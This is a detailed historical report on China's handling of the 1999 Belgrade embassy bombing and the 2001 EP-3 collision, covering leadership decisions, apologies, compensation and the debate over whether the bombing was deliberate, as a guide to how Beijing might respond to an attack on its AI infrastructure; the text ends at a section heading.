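# How China handled the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing and the 2001 EP-3 collision, and what that implies for an attack on its AI infrastructure

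## What happened in 1999 and 2001?

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects electronic signals, collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The United States called the bombing a mistake and the collision an accident. China rejected the American explanation of the bombing and blamed the American plane for the collision.

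Both disputes ended without fighting, after weeks or months of talks about apologies and money. They are rare examples of how China's leaders respond when an encounter with US forces kills Chinese citizens, so they are one place to start in asking how Beijing would respond to an attack on the data centres, chips and power supply that its artificial intelligence depends on.

### Relations in the spring of 1999

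The US-led NATO alliance began bombing Yugoslavia in late March 1999 to stop Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a Yugoslav province. Russia and China were the strongest opponents of the campaign. NATO did not ask the UN Security Council for approval because both countries could veto it (US Congressional Research Service, April 1999). On 26 March, China voted with Russia and Namibia for a resolution demanding an immediate halt to the air strikes. It failed by 3 votes to 12.

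Beijing argued that the strikes interfered in Yugoslavia's internal affairs, that they broke the UN Charter because the UN had not authorised them, and that Kosovo's future should be negotiated. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) also describes Chinese concern about separatism closer to home. Chinese newspapers compared Kosovo's separatists with those in Tibet and Xinjiang, and with Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a breakaway province. *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (Wu, 2008), a Chinese scholar's study of three post-Cold War crises, adds that Beijing feared the United States might one day attack China in a similar way, using the protection of minorities in Xinjiang as a pretext.

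Trade talks had also gone badly. In April 1999 China's premier, Zhu Rongji, travelled to the United States hoping to settle the terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Bill Clinton turned down the Chinese offer at the last minute, and Zhu went home to complaints that he had conceded too much. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress were accusing China of nuclear espionage. This was awkward for Jiang Zemin, China's president and Communist Party leader, who had paid a state visit to the United States in 1997, hosted Clinton in 1998 and agreed to work towards a "strategic partnership". By the time of the embassy bombing, the Chinese leaders most identified with good relations had achieved little through them.

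### The bombing, May to December 1999

*Shared Victimhood*, an article on Chinese press coverage of the war, notes that China's embassy kept working through the air campaign, although most NATO countries had withdrawn their diplomats from Yugoslavia. The bombs struck at about 11:45 p.m. in Belgrade, 5:45 a.m. on Saturday 8 May in Beijing. They killed Shao Yunhuan, 48, of the state news agency Xinhua, and a married couple, Xu Xinghu, 29, and Zhu Ying, 27, of the newspaper *Guangming Daily* (ages from the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalists Killed in 1999*, 2000). The United States said that it had meant to bomb the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away, but that an intelligence officer had got its location wrong.

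Published accounts disagree about how many aircraft took part. Wu writes of two B-2 bombers. In the official American explanation to the Chinese government, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), Pickering said a single B-2 from a base in Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs. Two Pentagon statements are consistent with his version. The defence secretary, William Cohen, blamed "one of our planes" in *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, and Hamre blamed one air crew in *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. China disputed much of what Pickering said, but its Foreign Ministry repeated the passage about the single B-2 in *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) and did not list it among China's objections. This report therefore uses Pickering's figures of one aircraft and five bombs.

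Counts of the injured also vary, from 20 to 27. Pickering offered sympathy to 20 injured embassy staff. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* counts 21 wounded diplomatic personnel. Dumbaugh gives 27, the number of injured people covered by the later compensation. The best figure for embassy staff is probably 21, because it comes from their employer and differs by only one from the US government's count. Numbers from the first hours are less reliable. Beijing's initial declaration, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2000), reported three missiles, two dead and two missing.

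China's leaders met that Saturday morning. The government issued its statement, a vice foreign minister summoned the US ambassador, James Sasser, and China's UN delegation called an emergency session of the Security Council. At the session, the delegation accused NATO of a flagrant attack, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack* (1999). By the afternoon, students were marching on the US embassy in Beijing.

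The protests lasted four days, and the streets were quiet by 12 May. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated outside American and other NATO missions in Beijing and five other cities, throwing rocks and paint. In Chengdu they set fire to the US consul general's residence, and in Guangzhou they tried to burn down the consulate. Sasser and his staff could not leave the Beijing embassy for several days. On the evening of 9 May Hu Jintao, China's vice president, went on television to endorse lawful protest and warn against disorder.

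On the first day, Sasser apologised in Beijing, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter to the Chinese embassy in Washington, and Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake. Clinton wrote to Jiang on 9 May and apologised again in public on 10 May. Chinese state media carried none of this until 11 May. The delay annoyed American officials, as did Jiang's initial refusal to take a call from Clinton. Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, complained about both in Senate testimony, available from the USC US-China Institute as *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

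On 10 May the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, gave Sasser four demands: an official public apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of its results, and severe punishment of those responsible. The same day China suspended high-level military contacts, arms-control consultations and the human rights dialogue. Talks on WTO entry stopped too. A special flight brought the wounded and the ashes of the dead to Beijing on 12 May, and Jiang spoke at a rally for them the next day. On 14 May Jiang finally took Clinton's call. Clinton expressed regret again and promised an investigation and a personal envoy to report its findings. In Wu's account, the tension began to ease with this call.

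The envoy was Thomas Pickering, the under secretary of state for political affairs, who arrived in Beijing in mid-June with the explanation that China rejected. Money proved easier to agree on than causes:

- On 30 July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and to the families of the dead. It called the payment "voluntary" and "humanitarian" so as not to admit legal liability, and paid on 25 August.
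- On 16 December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions.

China's payment of $2.87 million depended on the American payment, which Congress still had to fund. The Chinese foreign ministry left the $2.87 million out of both its chronologies.

### Relations in early 2001

George W. Bush became president in January 2001. Clinton had spoken of building a partnership with China, but the new administration regarded it as a "strategic competitor". The Pentagon was planning to change its military strategy, with China as the main concern. Chinese policy experts were still debating how to respond to these shifts when the collision happened.

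The dispute over American reconnaissance flights near China began before the new administration took office. At a maritime security meeting in Honolulu in May 2000, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, complained that the flights came too close. The Americans replied that the planes were in international airspace and the flights would continue. From the second half of 2000, American planes flew four or five missions a week about 50 miles off the Chinese coast, partly because the end of the Kosovo war had freed aircraft from Europe.

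This stemmed from a disagreement about the law of the sea. A coastal state's territorial waters reach 12 nautical miles from shore. Its exclusive economic zone, where it controls fishing and other resources, reaches up to 200. The United States holds that military aircraft may fly freely over the zone, while China holds that a coastal state may object.

In December 2000 Chinese fighters began to intercept American reconnaissance flights more aggressively. The United States protested that month and again in January. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later showed a video, shot on 24 January, of a Chinese fighter struggling to hold its speed about 20 feet from an American plane. During another interception Wang Wei, the pilot whose fighter later collided with the EP-3, flew close enough for the Americans to read an e-mail address he held up on a sheet of paper. The two governments were still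 holding high-level talks. Qian Qichen, the vice premier and a former foreign minister, met President Bush in Washington on 22 March, ten days before the collision.

### The collision, April to July 2001

The EP-3 took off from Kadena, an American air base on the Japanese island of Okinawa. It was five hours into its mission when two Chinese F-8 fighters, one flown by Wang, met it over the South China Sea, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. Wang made two close passes, and on a third his jet struck the American plane at 9:07 a.m. The EP-3's propeller nearly sliced the fighter in half and Wang ejected over the sea, according to *What happens when there are serious incidents?*, from the Australian think tank ASPI. Chinese ships and aircraft searched for days but never found his body. *Eleven Days, Part II*, The Wire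 China's oral history of the crisis, describes the search as increasingly desperate.

The EP-3 fell 5,000 to 8,000 feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. It had lost its nose cone and the use of one engine. Osborn headed for the nearest runway, at Wang's base in Lingshui on Hainan, while the crew destroyed what secret equipment they could. He landed 26 minutes after the collision. The crew had sent distress calls on the way, but it is still unclear whether anyone at the base heard them.

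The US command put the collision about 70 miles from Hainan, and the Chinese government put it at 104 kilometres, or 65 miles. Darryl Johnson, who ran the State Department's day-to-day work on the crisis, recalled 110 nautical miles in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), but that oral history was recorded years later and the figure looks like a slip of memory. At any of these distances, the planes were well outside China's territorial waters and inside its economic zone.

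The two governments also disagreed about the cause. China's foreign ministry said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighters. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, replied that the EP-3 was a lumbering aircraft the size of an airliner and that the fighter could fly twice as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) supports Blair's account, concluding that Wang was probably trying to impress or intimidate the Americans and misjudged the pass. Wu, writing from a Chinese perspective, comes close to agreeing, noting that Beijing stopped pressing its claim once negotiations began and that this casts some doubt on the PLA's account.

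The collision happened on a Sunday, when Jiang and other leaders were out of Beijing planting trees. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral and naval aviator, asked for a meeting at once but did not get one until the evening, when Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong demanded an explanation and refused access to the crew. The rest of the standoff went as follows.

| Date | Event |
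|---|---|
| 2 April | Bush publicly calls for the return of the crew and the plane |
| 3 April | Jiang says the United States bears full responsibility and must stop its flights near the coast; around midnight an American general sees the crew for the first time |
| 4 April | Jiang leaves on a planned tour of Latin America; Secretary of State Colin Powell expresses regret over the pilot and writes to Qian |
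| 5 April | Bush expresses regret; Prueher and Zhou sketch a plan for ending the dispute |
| 6–10 April | The two sides argue over the wording of an American letter |
| 11 April | Prueher delivers the letter, which says "very sorry" twice; China announces the crew's release on humanitarian grounds |
| 12 April | The 24 Americans leave Hainan on a chartered airliner |

After the 2001 collision, Chinese students wanted to demonstrate as they had in 1999, but the government stopped them. *Powerful Patriots* (Weiss 2008), a study of when authoritarian governments permit protests against foreign countries, seeks to explain why the government allowed protests in 1999 but not in 2001.

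China kept the aircraft longer than it held the crew. American technicians judged that the EP-3 could fly home after repairs, but China refused to let it leave under its own power after the United States resumed reconnaissance flights on 7 May. On 29 May the two sides agreed to take it apart, and a Russian cargo plane carried the fuselage out of Hainan on 3 July. China billed the United States about $1 million, which included the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China rejected as unacceptable.

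### The people and the institutions

In both years the Politburo Standing Committee, a small group of senior Communist Party leaders, had the final say in China. Jiang headed it as the party's general secretary, and Hu and Zhu were members. Jiang also chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The defence ministry commands no forces and mainly deals with foreigners. The foreign ministry handled the negotiations in both cases, even though the PLA was holding the EP-3 and its crew in 2001.

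The Chinese team barely changed between the two events, while the American one changed completely.

| Post | May 1999 | April 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese president and party leader | Jiang Zemin | Jiang Zemin |
| Chinese vice president | Hu Jintao | Hu Jintao |
| Chinese premier | Zhu Rongji | Zhu Rongji |
| Vice premier, senior voice on foreign policy | Qian Qichen | Qian Qichen |
| Chinese foreign minister | Tang Jiaxuan | Tang Jiaxuan |
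| Chinese defence minister | Chi Haotian | Chi Haotian |
| Chinese ambassador in Washington | Li Zhaoxing | Yang Jiechi |
| US president | Bill Clinton | George W. Bush |
| US secretary of state | Madeleine Albright | Colin Powell |
| US ambassador in Beijing | James Sasser | Joseph Prueher |

The Chinese officials who handled the EP-3 collision had held the same jobs during the embassy bombing and could apply what they had learned from it. Their American counterparts were new to their jobs, and the collision was the Bush administration's first major foreign policy crisis.

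### Why scholars call them near crises

Swaine, in *Understanding the Historical Record*, the opening chapter of a joint American and Chinese study, classifies both the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision as "near crises" because neither carried a realistic probability of military conflict. The political scientist Patrick James coined the term for disputes in which both sides see the threat and feel the time pressure but see no greater chance of fighting. A full international crisis, on one standard definition, which Wu adopts, requires a change in a state's surroundings, a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities.

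The events of 1999 and 2001 support this fairly well. In 1999 the threat to basic values was clear, since foreign bombs had destroyed a Chinese embassy, and Beijing had to respond within hours. Yet it retaliated by suspending talks and allowing angry street protests. In 2001, according to Wu, China's leaders decided early on that the collision was an accident and that they wanted to settle it soon. Wu even doubts that the collision was itself a crisis, and blames the way both governments handled it for turning it into one.

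Scholars compare the two incidents with the 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, and each side prepared for escalation. Swaine classes that episode as a full crisis.

The 2001 collision came closer to a full crisis than the label "near crisis" suggests. The Pentagon ordered three destroyers on their way home from the Gulf to move closer to Hainan, and Blair reportedly proposed sending carriers too. The White House withdrew the destroyers on 3 April and rejected the carrier proposal. If it had not, scholars might now class the collision with the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis. Swaine also warns that near crises can seriously damage relations and make a full crisis more likely later. The classification still matters a good deal for predicting Chinese behaviour, because on both occasions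 Beijing chose its response without expecting a war.

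## Did China's leaders think the United States had acted deliberately?

After the 1999 embassy bombing, China went no further than protests, demands and suspended talks. If its leaders believed that Washington had bombed the embassy on purpose, that restraint is some evidence of how Beijing responds to a deliberate attack. The evidence is much weaker if they privately put the bombing down to incompetence. In public they rejected the American explanation throughout, but they had reasons to do that whatever they believed.

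### The American explanation

Five weeks after Pickering presented the US findings in Beijing, CIA director Tenet gave Congress a fuller version (Tenet 1999, *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*). Both men said that an officer had located the target by a bad method, that the databases which should have exposed the mistake were out of date, and that nobody who reviewed the target had noticed either problem.

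The CIA began considering the Yugoslav arms-procurement agency as a target in March 1999. The arms agency's street address was 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington looked for the building on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997, but none of them marked it.

The officer then estimated its position with a technique that the US military teaches for finding distant points on land. The maps did show two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, and the officer knew their street addresses. The officer drew parallel lines from those buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers would match where the lines met it. This works only if the numbers on both streets run in the same sequence,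 with odd and even numbers on the same sides. They did not, so the method led to the Chinese embassy instead of the intended headquarters.

A search of other records should have caught this mistake. The embassy had moved in 1996 from Old Belgrade, about four miles away. Its new address was in the telephone book, American diplomats had visited it, and Pickering admitted that a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct location. But nobody had entered the move in the databases that military planners use, so they found no embassies or hospitals near the target. The list of buildings that pilots must not hit also had the old address, and satellite pictures showed no flag or seal.

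The people who reviewed the target also missed the error. CIA staff discussed it at three meetings without asking how the officer had found the building. They sent the military a file without noting that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and the Pentagon took it as fact. Those reviewers compared the file's coordinates with the ones a mapping analyst had entered in a database, which could only confirm that the two sets matched. Tenet said the CIA did not normally assemble target files on its own and had no guidelines for doing so.

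An intelligence officer whose job had nothing to do with the target came close to stopping the strike. He had heard about it by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building, though he never suspected that the building was an embassy. On 4 May he telephoned the officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubts, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he came back on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He called Naples again and reached another officer, who told him that the bomber was already on its way. Officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building was a legitimate target even if it was not the agency's headquarters.

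In April 2000, eleven months after the bombing, the CIA announced that it had dismissed one mid-level employee and disciplined six others, including a senior officer and four managers. Swan (2000), reporting for the Voice of America, described warnings and letters of reprimand that also ruled out raises and promotions for a year. These penalties fell well short of the severe punishment China had demanded. Tenet praised one official who had raised concerns about the target, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. In a lawsuit covered in the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, a CIA operative using the name "Mitford" claimed that his boss could have prevented the bombing by asking people who knew Belgrade. His lawyers said that the agency had falsely blamed junior and middle-ranking staff.

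### Why China rejected it

Tang Jiaxuan told Pickering that the Chinese government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. China's main argument, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, was that the United States must have known where the embassy was. The Independent reported that state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal and that the foreign ministry complained that an old map was not a good enough explanation.

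The complaint about the map was a little unfair to Pickering, who had told his hosts that the cause was more than a map error. But he conceded that some early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". *Die Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft in Belgrad* (Wagener 2000), a German study that draws on interviews in Washington, notes that European observers, like the Chinese, had found the first explanation, a mapping error, too simple.

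Many people in China doubted that such an advanced military could make such a basic mistake. Wagener quotes a Hong Kong newspaper, *Ta Kung Pao*, which asked how agencies that "poke into every nook and corner" could mistake a large embassy for something else. He also reports that nearly everyone he interviewed, including people who broadly accepted the American account, was troubled that the only target the CIA had chosen, out of about 900 that NATO attacked in the war, turned out to be the Chinese embassy.

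That coincidence is less suspicious than it looks, because an agency picking a target by itself for the first time, without guidelines, is more likely to get it wrong than a military staff that picks targets every day. Wagener suggests another reason for haste, which is that NATO was running short of targets. Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified that the embassy was the only case in the campaign in which planners had chosen a legitimate target but located it in the wrong building. One would expect a single such error if the usual procedure worked and the CIA's improvised one did not, but also if somebody had slipped in a false target. Hamre's testimony therefore could not persuade anyone who already suspected a plot.

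Where the bombs fell gave Beijing a more specific reason for suspicion. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt 1999) reported that, according to American officials and a Western diplomat, the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre. They also said that two of the three dead were intelligence officers, which China denied. An exasperated Pentagon official told Schmitt that this was exactly why the Chinese did not believe the American explanation.

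Pickering argued that the United States had nothing to gain from bombing the embassy deliberately. Clinton had defended his China policy against heavy criticism at home, and Washington needed China's help in the Security Council to end the Kosovo war. Pickering also addressed a theory that he had heard some Chinese held, that a few officials had conspired to wreck relations with Beijing. He called this inconceivable because the errors had arisen in three separate places, some of them as early as 1997. The errors were not really independent, since one stale address explains why both the databases and the reviewers missed the first mistake. A sceptic therefore has less reason to think it improbable that three accidental failures would involve the same embassy.

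### The allegations of a deliberate strike

In October 1999 two newspapers, the London *Observer* and Denmark's *Politiken*, published what is still the most detailed case against the American account. Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy (1999), in *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately*, reported that NATO had removed the embassy from its list of prohibited targets because it had detected the embassy relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. They cited senior military and intelligence sources in Europe and the United States, and wrote that three more NATO officers had confirmed the story in detail: a flight controller in Naples, an intelligence officer monitoring Yugoslav radio from Macedonia, and a senior officer in Brussels.

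The officer in Macedonia said that the army's signals disappeared for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Slobodan Milosevic's residence on 23 April, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*. The newspapers reported that NATO then traced new transmissions to the embassy. They also reported that a "don't hit" map in Naples showed the embassy in the right place, which contradicts Pickering. The *Observer* speculated that China would have helped because it wanted information about the F-117, an American stealth aircraft that Yugoslav forces had shot down in March.

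A second *Observer* article in November, which Wagener summarises, emphasised the strike's precision. It said the bombs wrecked the southern end of the building, including the military attaché's office, but left the ambassador's Mercedes and four flower pots at the front entrance untouched. It quoted an American colonel boasting about "great targeting" the morning after the strike.

Britain and the United States denied all this, as they would have done whether or not it was true. The independent inquiries are more useful:

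- The defence analyst William Arkin, a critic of the air war, concluded that the CIA had simply misread a map. He gave Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000) an account that closely matches Tenet's. The media watch group FAIR objected, in FAIR's *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, that Arkin had interviewed only American officers, although the allegations came largely from Europeans.
- The *New York Times* sent its reporter Steven Lee Myers to Europe for more than a month to interview NATO and other officials, according to FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*. His article of April 2000 said that the inquiry had found no evidence of a deliberate act. Even so, In These Times (2000), an American magazine sympathetic to the *Observer*'s case, thought that the article conveyed doubts about the official story.

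A declassified phone call also supports the view that the bombing was an accident. Clinton spoke to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, from Air Force One on the afternoon of 8 May. *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999), the White House's notes of the call, records Clinton joking bitterly about what a "great" day it had been. Blair said that these things happen, and Clinton replied that he had said the same. Two leaders who had just ordered an attack on a Chinese embassy would probably not talk like this. The call is much weaker evidence about whether someone more junior knew what the building was.

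The strike's accuracy is weak evidence that it was deliberate. Satellite-guided bombs go to the coordinates planners give them, so they would have hit the embassy just as accurately if the planners had the wrong address. Wagener also points out that these bombs do not steer towards radio signals, contrary to one popular theory. He reviews six theories of a plot. In four, Americans bombed the embassy to punish China, damage its intelligence service, sabotage Clinton's China policy or kill Serbian leaders sheltering there. In the other two, Chinese hardliners or a Yugoslav agent fed the CIA false information. He finds no conclusive proof for any of them, and thinks a deliberate strike is hard to imagine because the political damage far outweighed any gain and officials would have struggled to keep it secret for months.

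An accident therefore seems much more likely than a deliberate strike. The unnamed NATO officers are the main reason for not being certain.

Unlike these investigators, though, China's leaders knew what their own embassy had been doing. If it housed an intelligence centre, or if it had been helping the Yugoslav army (which China denied), they could see a motive for attacking it that an outsider could only guess at.

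### What Chinese leaders and experts believed in 1999

China's public statements are a poor guide to what its leaders privately believed. Within hours of the bombing, China's delegation told the Security Council that NATO had fired missiles at the embassy "from different angles", according to the United Nations record, which implies careful aim. Beijing could not have investigated by then. The accusation was also useful, because a country can ask for more after a deliberate attack than after an accident. Wagener even calls the bombing a stroke of luck for the Chinese leadership, especially its hawks.

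There is little direct evidence of what the leaders said to each other, and the party has not released full minutes of their meetings. Some of Jiang's remarks to an emergency meeting of the Politburo, which includes the Standing Committee, have become public. He said he was shocked and indignant and that nobody could bully the Chinese people. He added that if Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai had not given China nuclear weapons and satellites, "I fear we would have been attacked earlier on."

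Taken literally, this means Jiang regarded the bombing as an attack by a hostile power. It deserves some weight because he said it privately to colleagues. But Jiang was the leader most associated with friendship towards Washington, and that friendship had just embarrassed him, so he had good reason to sound tough to them. The published remarks also do not show whom he blamed.

Wu Baiyi, a Chinese analyst (not the Wu who wrote *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace*), has described the orders from the first leadership meetings. The passages Weiss quotes concern students, public opinion and the danger of disorder. They show what worried the leaders at home, but not whether they thought the strike was intentional.

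The evidence is better for beliefs outside the top leadership. Weiss concluded from interviews in China in 2006 and 2007 that only a small minority of foreign policy experts there thought the bombing was an accident. She gives no count, and although she interviewed more than 100 people for her wider project, her note to this claim cites two of those interviews and two published works, one of them Wu Baiyi's. A 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts found opinion more divided, with 16 saying they thought the bombing was intentional. Of those 16, 14 did not suspect Clinton of being involved.

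That last number suggests that experts typically suspected the CIA, the Pentagon or some group within them, which is also the theory Pickering had tried to rebut. If so, the bombing was deliberate but the American government had not decided on it, and the president's apology could be sincere. It would also make sense to demand an investigation and the punishment of the culprits, as China did, since both would be pointless if Clinton had given the order himself.

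Another common view was that the strike was a test. Weiss cites a Chinese military expert who told the newspaper *Southern Weekend*, three days after the strike, that its purpose was "to probe the Chinese government's reaction to international crises" and that the Americans also wanted to see how the Chinese public would react. Swaine writes that many Chinese analysts believe the United States sometimes provokes or manipulates crises to preserve its dominance and may want to test the resolve of rivals. According to Weiss, some officials also feared that the West had bombed the embassy to stir up unrest and expose the Communist Party as a feeble defender of the nation.

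The test theory requires less evidence than most accusations because it supposes that the Americans wanted to see China's response, so the strike needs no military purpose. A government that thinks it is being tested will want to look firm, so as not to invite a second test, but will also want to avoid losing control while the other side is watching. It is uncertain how far China's leaders reasoned this way.

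China's leaders were anxious about American power in general. The National Intelligence Council's *Recent Chinese Leadership Priorities and Their Implications for the United States* (1999) summarizes a meeting of thirteen American specialists on China at the end of June 1999. It reports growing anxiety among the leaders about American "hegemonism" that China was unable to counter. Leaders this anxious would find it easy to believe that the strike was deliberate. But this was a judgement by outsiders about the leaders' general outlook, and it does not show what they concluded about the bombing.

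### Why the collision was easier to treat as an accident

In 2001 the two sides disagreed about what happened in a few seconds of flight. China blamed a sudden turn by the EP-3, and the Americans blamed a reckless approach by the fighter. Prueher told Zhou Wenzhong on the first evening that the Chinese version was "physically impossible", and Blair told reporters that it was "pretty obvious as to who bumped into whom".

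Who was right about the collision hardly matters to the question of intent, because neither version requires anyone to have planned a crash. The Chinese version accuses the American pilot of, at worst, a reckless turn. Ramming a fighter with a propeller-driven aircraft would also have been an odd way to attack China, since the collision nearly killed the 24 Americans on board and left their plane at a Chinese airfield. The embassy, however, was a fixed building, and someone had chosen it as a target, entered its coordinates and sent a bomber from Missouri to destroy it, so an innocent explanation requires a long chain of errors.

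In 2001, Beijing could also blame Wang Wei's death on the American policy of flying surveillance missions, which was deliberate, without alleging that the collision was.

Chinese officials acted as if the collision had been an accident. The government's first statement on the bombing had condemned a "barbarian act" and a gross violation of China's sovereignty. The foreign ministry's first statement on the collision accused the American plane only of turning suddenly and of entering Chinese airspace and landing without permission. Chinese diplomats told the US embassy repeatedly that the incident should not do lasting harm to relations. On 7 April Jiang, then in Chile, compared it to an everyday accident, after which both parties say "excuse me". He was still demanding a gesture from Washington, but he would hardly have chosen that comparison if he had thought the Americans killed his pilot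 on purpose. The remark also fits Wu's account, in which the leaders had accepted early on that the collision was an accident.

### How much weight these beliefs can bear

Weiss warns against assuming that the opinions she heard in 2006 and 2007 were already held in the first hours of either crisis. More of her experts thought the collision could have been an accident than thought the bombing could have been. But in 1999 the Chinese media had described a barbarous attack for days and withheld the American apologies, while in 2001 the government had told the media to tone down their rhetoric and emphasise the technical details. In her view, the 2001 coverage probably helped create the belief that the collision was accidental. By the same reasoning, the 1999 coverage probably encouraged the belief that the bombing was deliberate. An expert's opinion years later may therefore partly reflect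 how the leaders decided to present each event, and may not be independent evidence of what the leaders thought.

She also argues that if the bombing had happened at the start of George W. Bush's presidency and the collision at the end of Clinton's, Beijing would have been much more likely to see the bombing as intentional escalation. Nobody can test this, but it fits what is known of Chinese attitudes to the two presidents. If she is right, China's leaders judged intent partly by who was president.

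Weiss's finding may still hold even if hardly any Chinese expert accepted that the bombing was an accident under Clinton. A more hostile president could not have convinced many more people of a plot, but the 2002 survey suggests that Bush would have changed whom the Chinese suspected. With Clinton in office, they could blame rogue officials and still deal with the president. They would have found that distinction much harder to make with a president who called China a strategic competitor.

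China's leaders very likely took seriously the possibility of a deliberate strike in the first days after the May 1999 bombing, and there is no sign that they ever fully accepted the American explanation. Several of them probably continued to suspect some part of the CIA or the US military, though this is far from certain. They are unlikely to have thought that Clinton ordered the bombing or that it was the start of a campaign against China. They asked his government to investigate, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) publicised his promise to tell the Chinese people the truth. They almost certainly regarded the 2001 collision itself as unplanned.

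The 1999 bombing is therefore at most an example of Chinese restraint after an attack that Beijing may have blamed on part of the American state, and for which the president apologised within a day. Washington did not admit to intending the attack, so China's response is only a limited guide to how it would react to an attack that Washington admitted was deliberate, whether on an embassy or a data centre.

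## How did China's leaders decide in the first days?

China's leaders condemned the United States within hours of the 1999 bombing and on the evening of the 2001 collision, but took longer to say what would satisfy them. In 1999 they presented their demands on the third day. In 2001 they agreed on their terms on the third day and presented them on the fourth.

Much of what is known about the leaders' meetings comes from two Chinese analysts, Wu Baiyi on the bombing and Zhang Tuosheng on the collision, who wrote in a book the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2006. Admiral Blair and David Bonfili gave an American view of the collision in the same book, and John Keefe, Ambassador Prueher's special assistant, wrote another American account. Paul Godwin, an American specialist on China's military, compared the two crises in a chapter of *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking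 Under Stress* (Scobell and Wortzel 2005). The Americans could describe the Chinese officials they dealt with but had to infer what the leaders above those officials were thinking.

### The weekend of 8 and 9 May 1999

The leaders met at about 10 a.m. on Saturday 8 May, some four hours after the bombs fell. Godwin, who calls this a Politburo meeting, writes that after considerable debate they made five decisions:

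- to condemn the bombing and have Ambassador Sasser pass China's strongest protest to NATO
- to demand a special meeting of the UN Security Council
- to send an aircraft to Belgrade to bring embassy staff home
- to guide organised protests at American missions in China
- to deploy enough police to keep order at those protests

According to Wu, the leaders also decided at the same meeting to set conditions for how Washington investigated the bombing. Godwin does not list this decision, and Tang Jiaxuan did not give Sasser the four demands until Monday afternoon. The leaders may have agreed on the demands in outline on Saturday and filled in the details later, or they may have first waited to see what Washington offered.

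Wu Baiyi puts more emphasis on the danger at home. According to the passages Weiss quotes, the security departments sent out a circular after the Saturday meeting telling officials to report more on public opinion, guide young people and students, and prevent chaos. Officials were to rely on persuasion and avoid stopping protests by force.

The leaders met again on Sunday afternoon, after a night in which crowds had set fire to the consul general's residence in Chengdu. Wu Baiyi writes that their focus had by then "clearly turned toward domestic stability". They arranged Hu Jintao's television speech and more police for the embassies. Wu adds that they also decided at this meeting to suspend the bilateral talks, because they thought the first American statements were inadequate. Stricter control of the crowds and a tougher line on Washington probably helped each other, since it is easier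 to send protesters home when the government is visibly doing something.

### Why Jiang did not take Clinton's call

Clinton tried to telephone Jiang after writing to him on 9 May, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May. Wu says this was because Washington first had to create the right atmosphere. Clinton apologized publicly on 10 May, American missions in China lowered their flags on 12 May, and on 13 May Clinton signed a book of condolence that the Chinese ambassador had brought to the White House.

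Godwin argues that the reason was a division within the Chinese leadership over policy towards the United States, and that Jiang gained from a slow settlement because it showed his critics that he could be tough. His evidence for the division is that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, published some articles favouring confrontation and others favouring pragmatism after Jiang's speech of 13 May. This evidence is indirect, but his argument helps to explain why Beijing also kept Pickering waiting until mid-June.

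Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China in 2001, gives a simpler reason in The Wire China's oral history. He says Chinese leaders do not take such calls during a crisis, and that Chinese contacts have told him their system does not allow "that kind of free play". In 2001 neither Jiang nor his foreign and defence ministers would come to the phone, even though they regarded the collision as an accident. This suggests that Jiang would have been slow to take Clinton's call in 1999 even if the leadership had been united and the Americans had apologised sooner.

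### Twelve hours of silence in 2001

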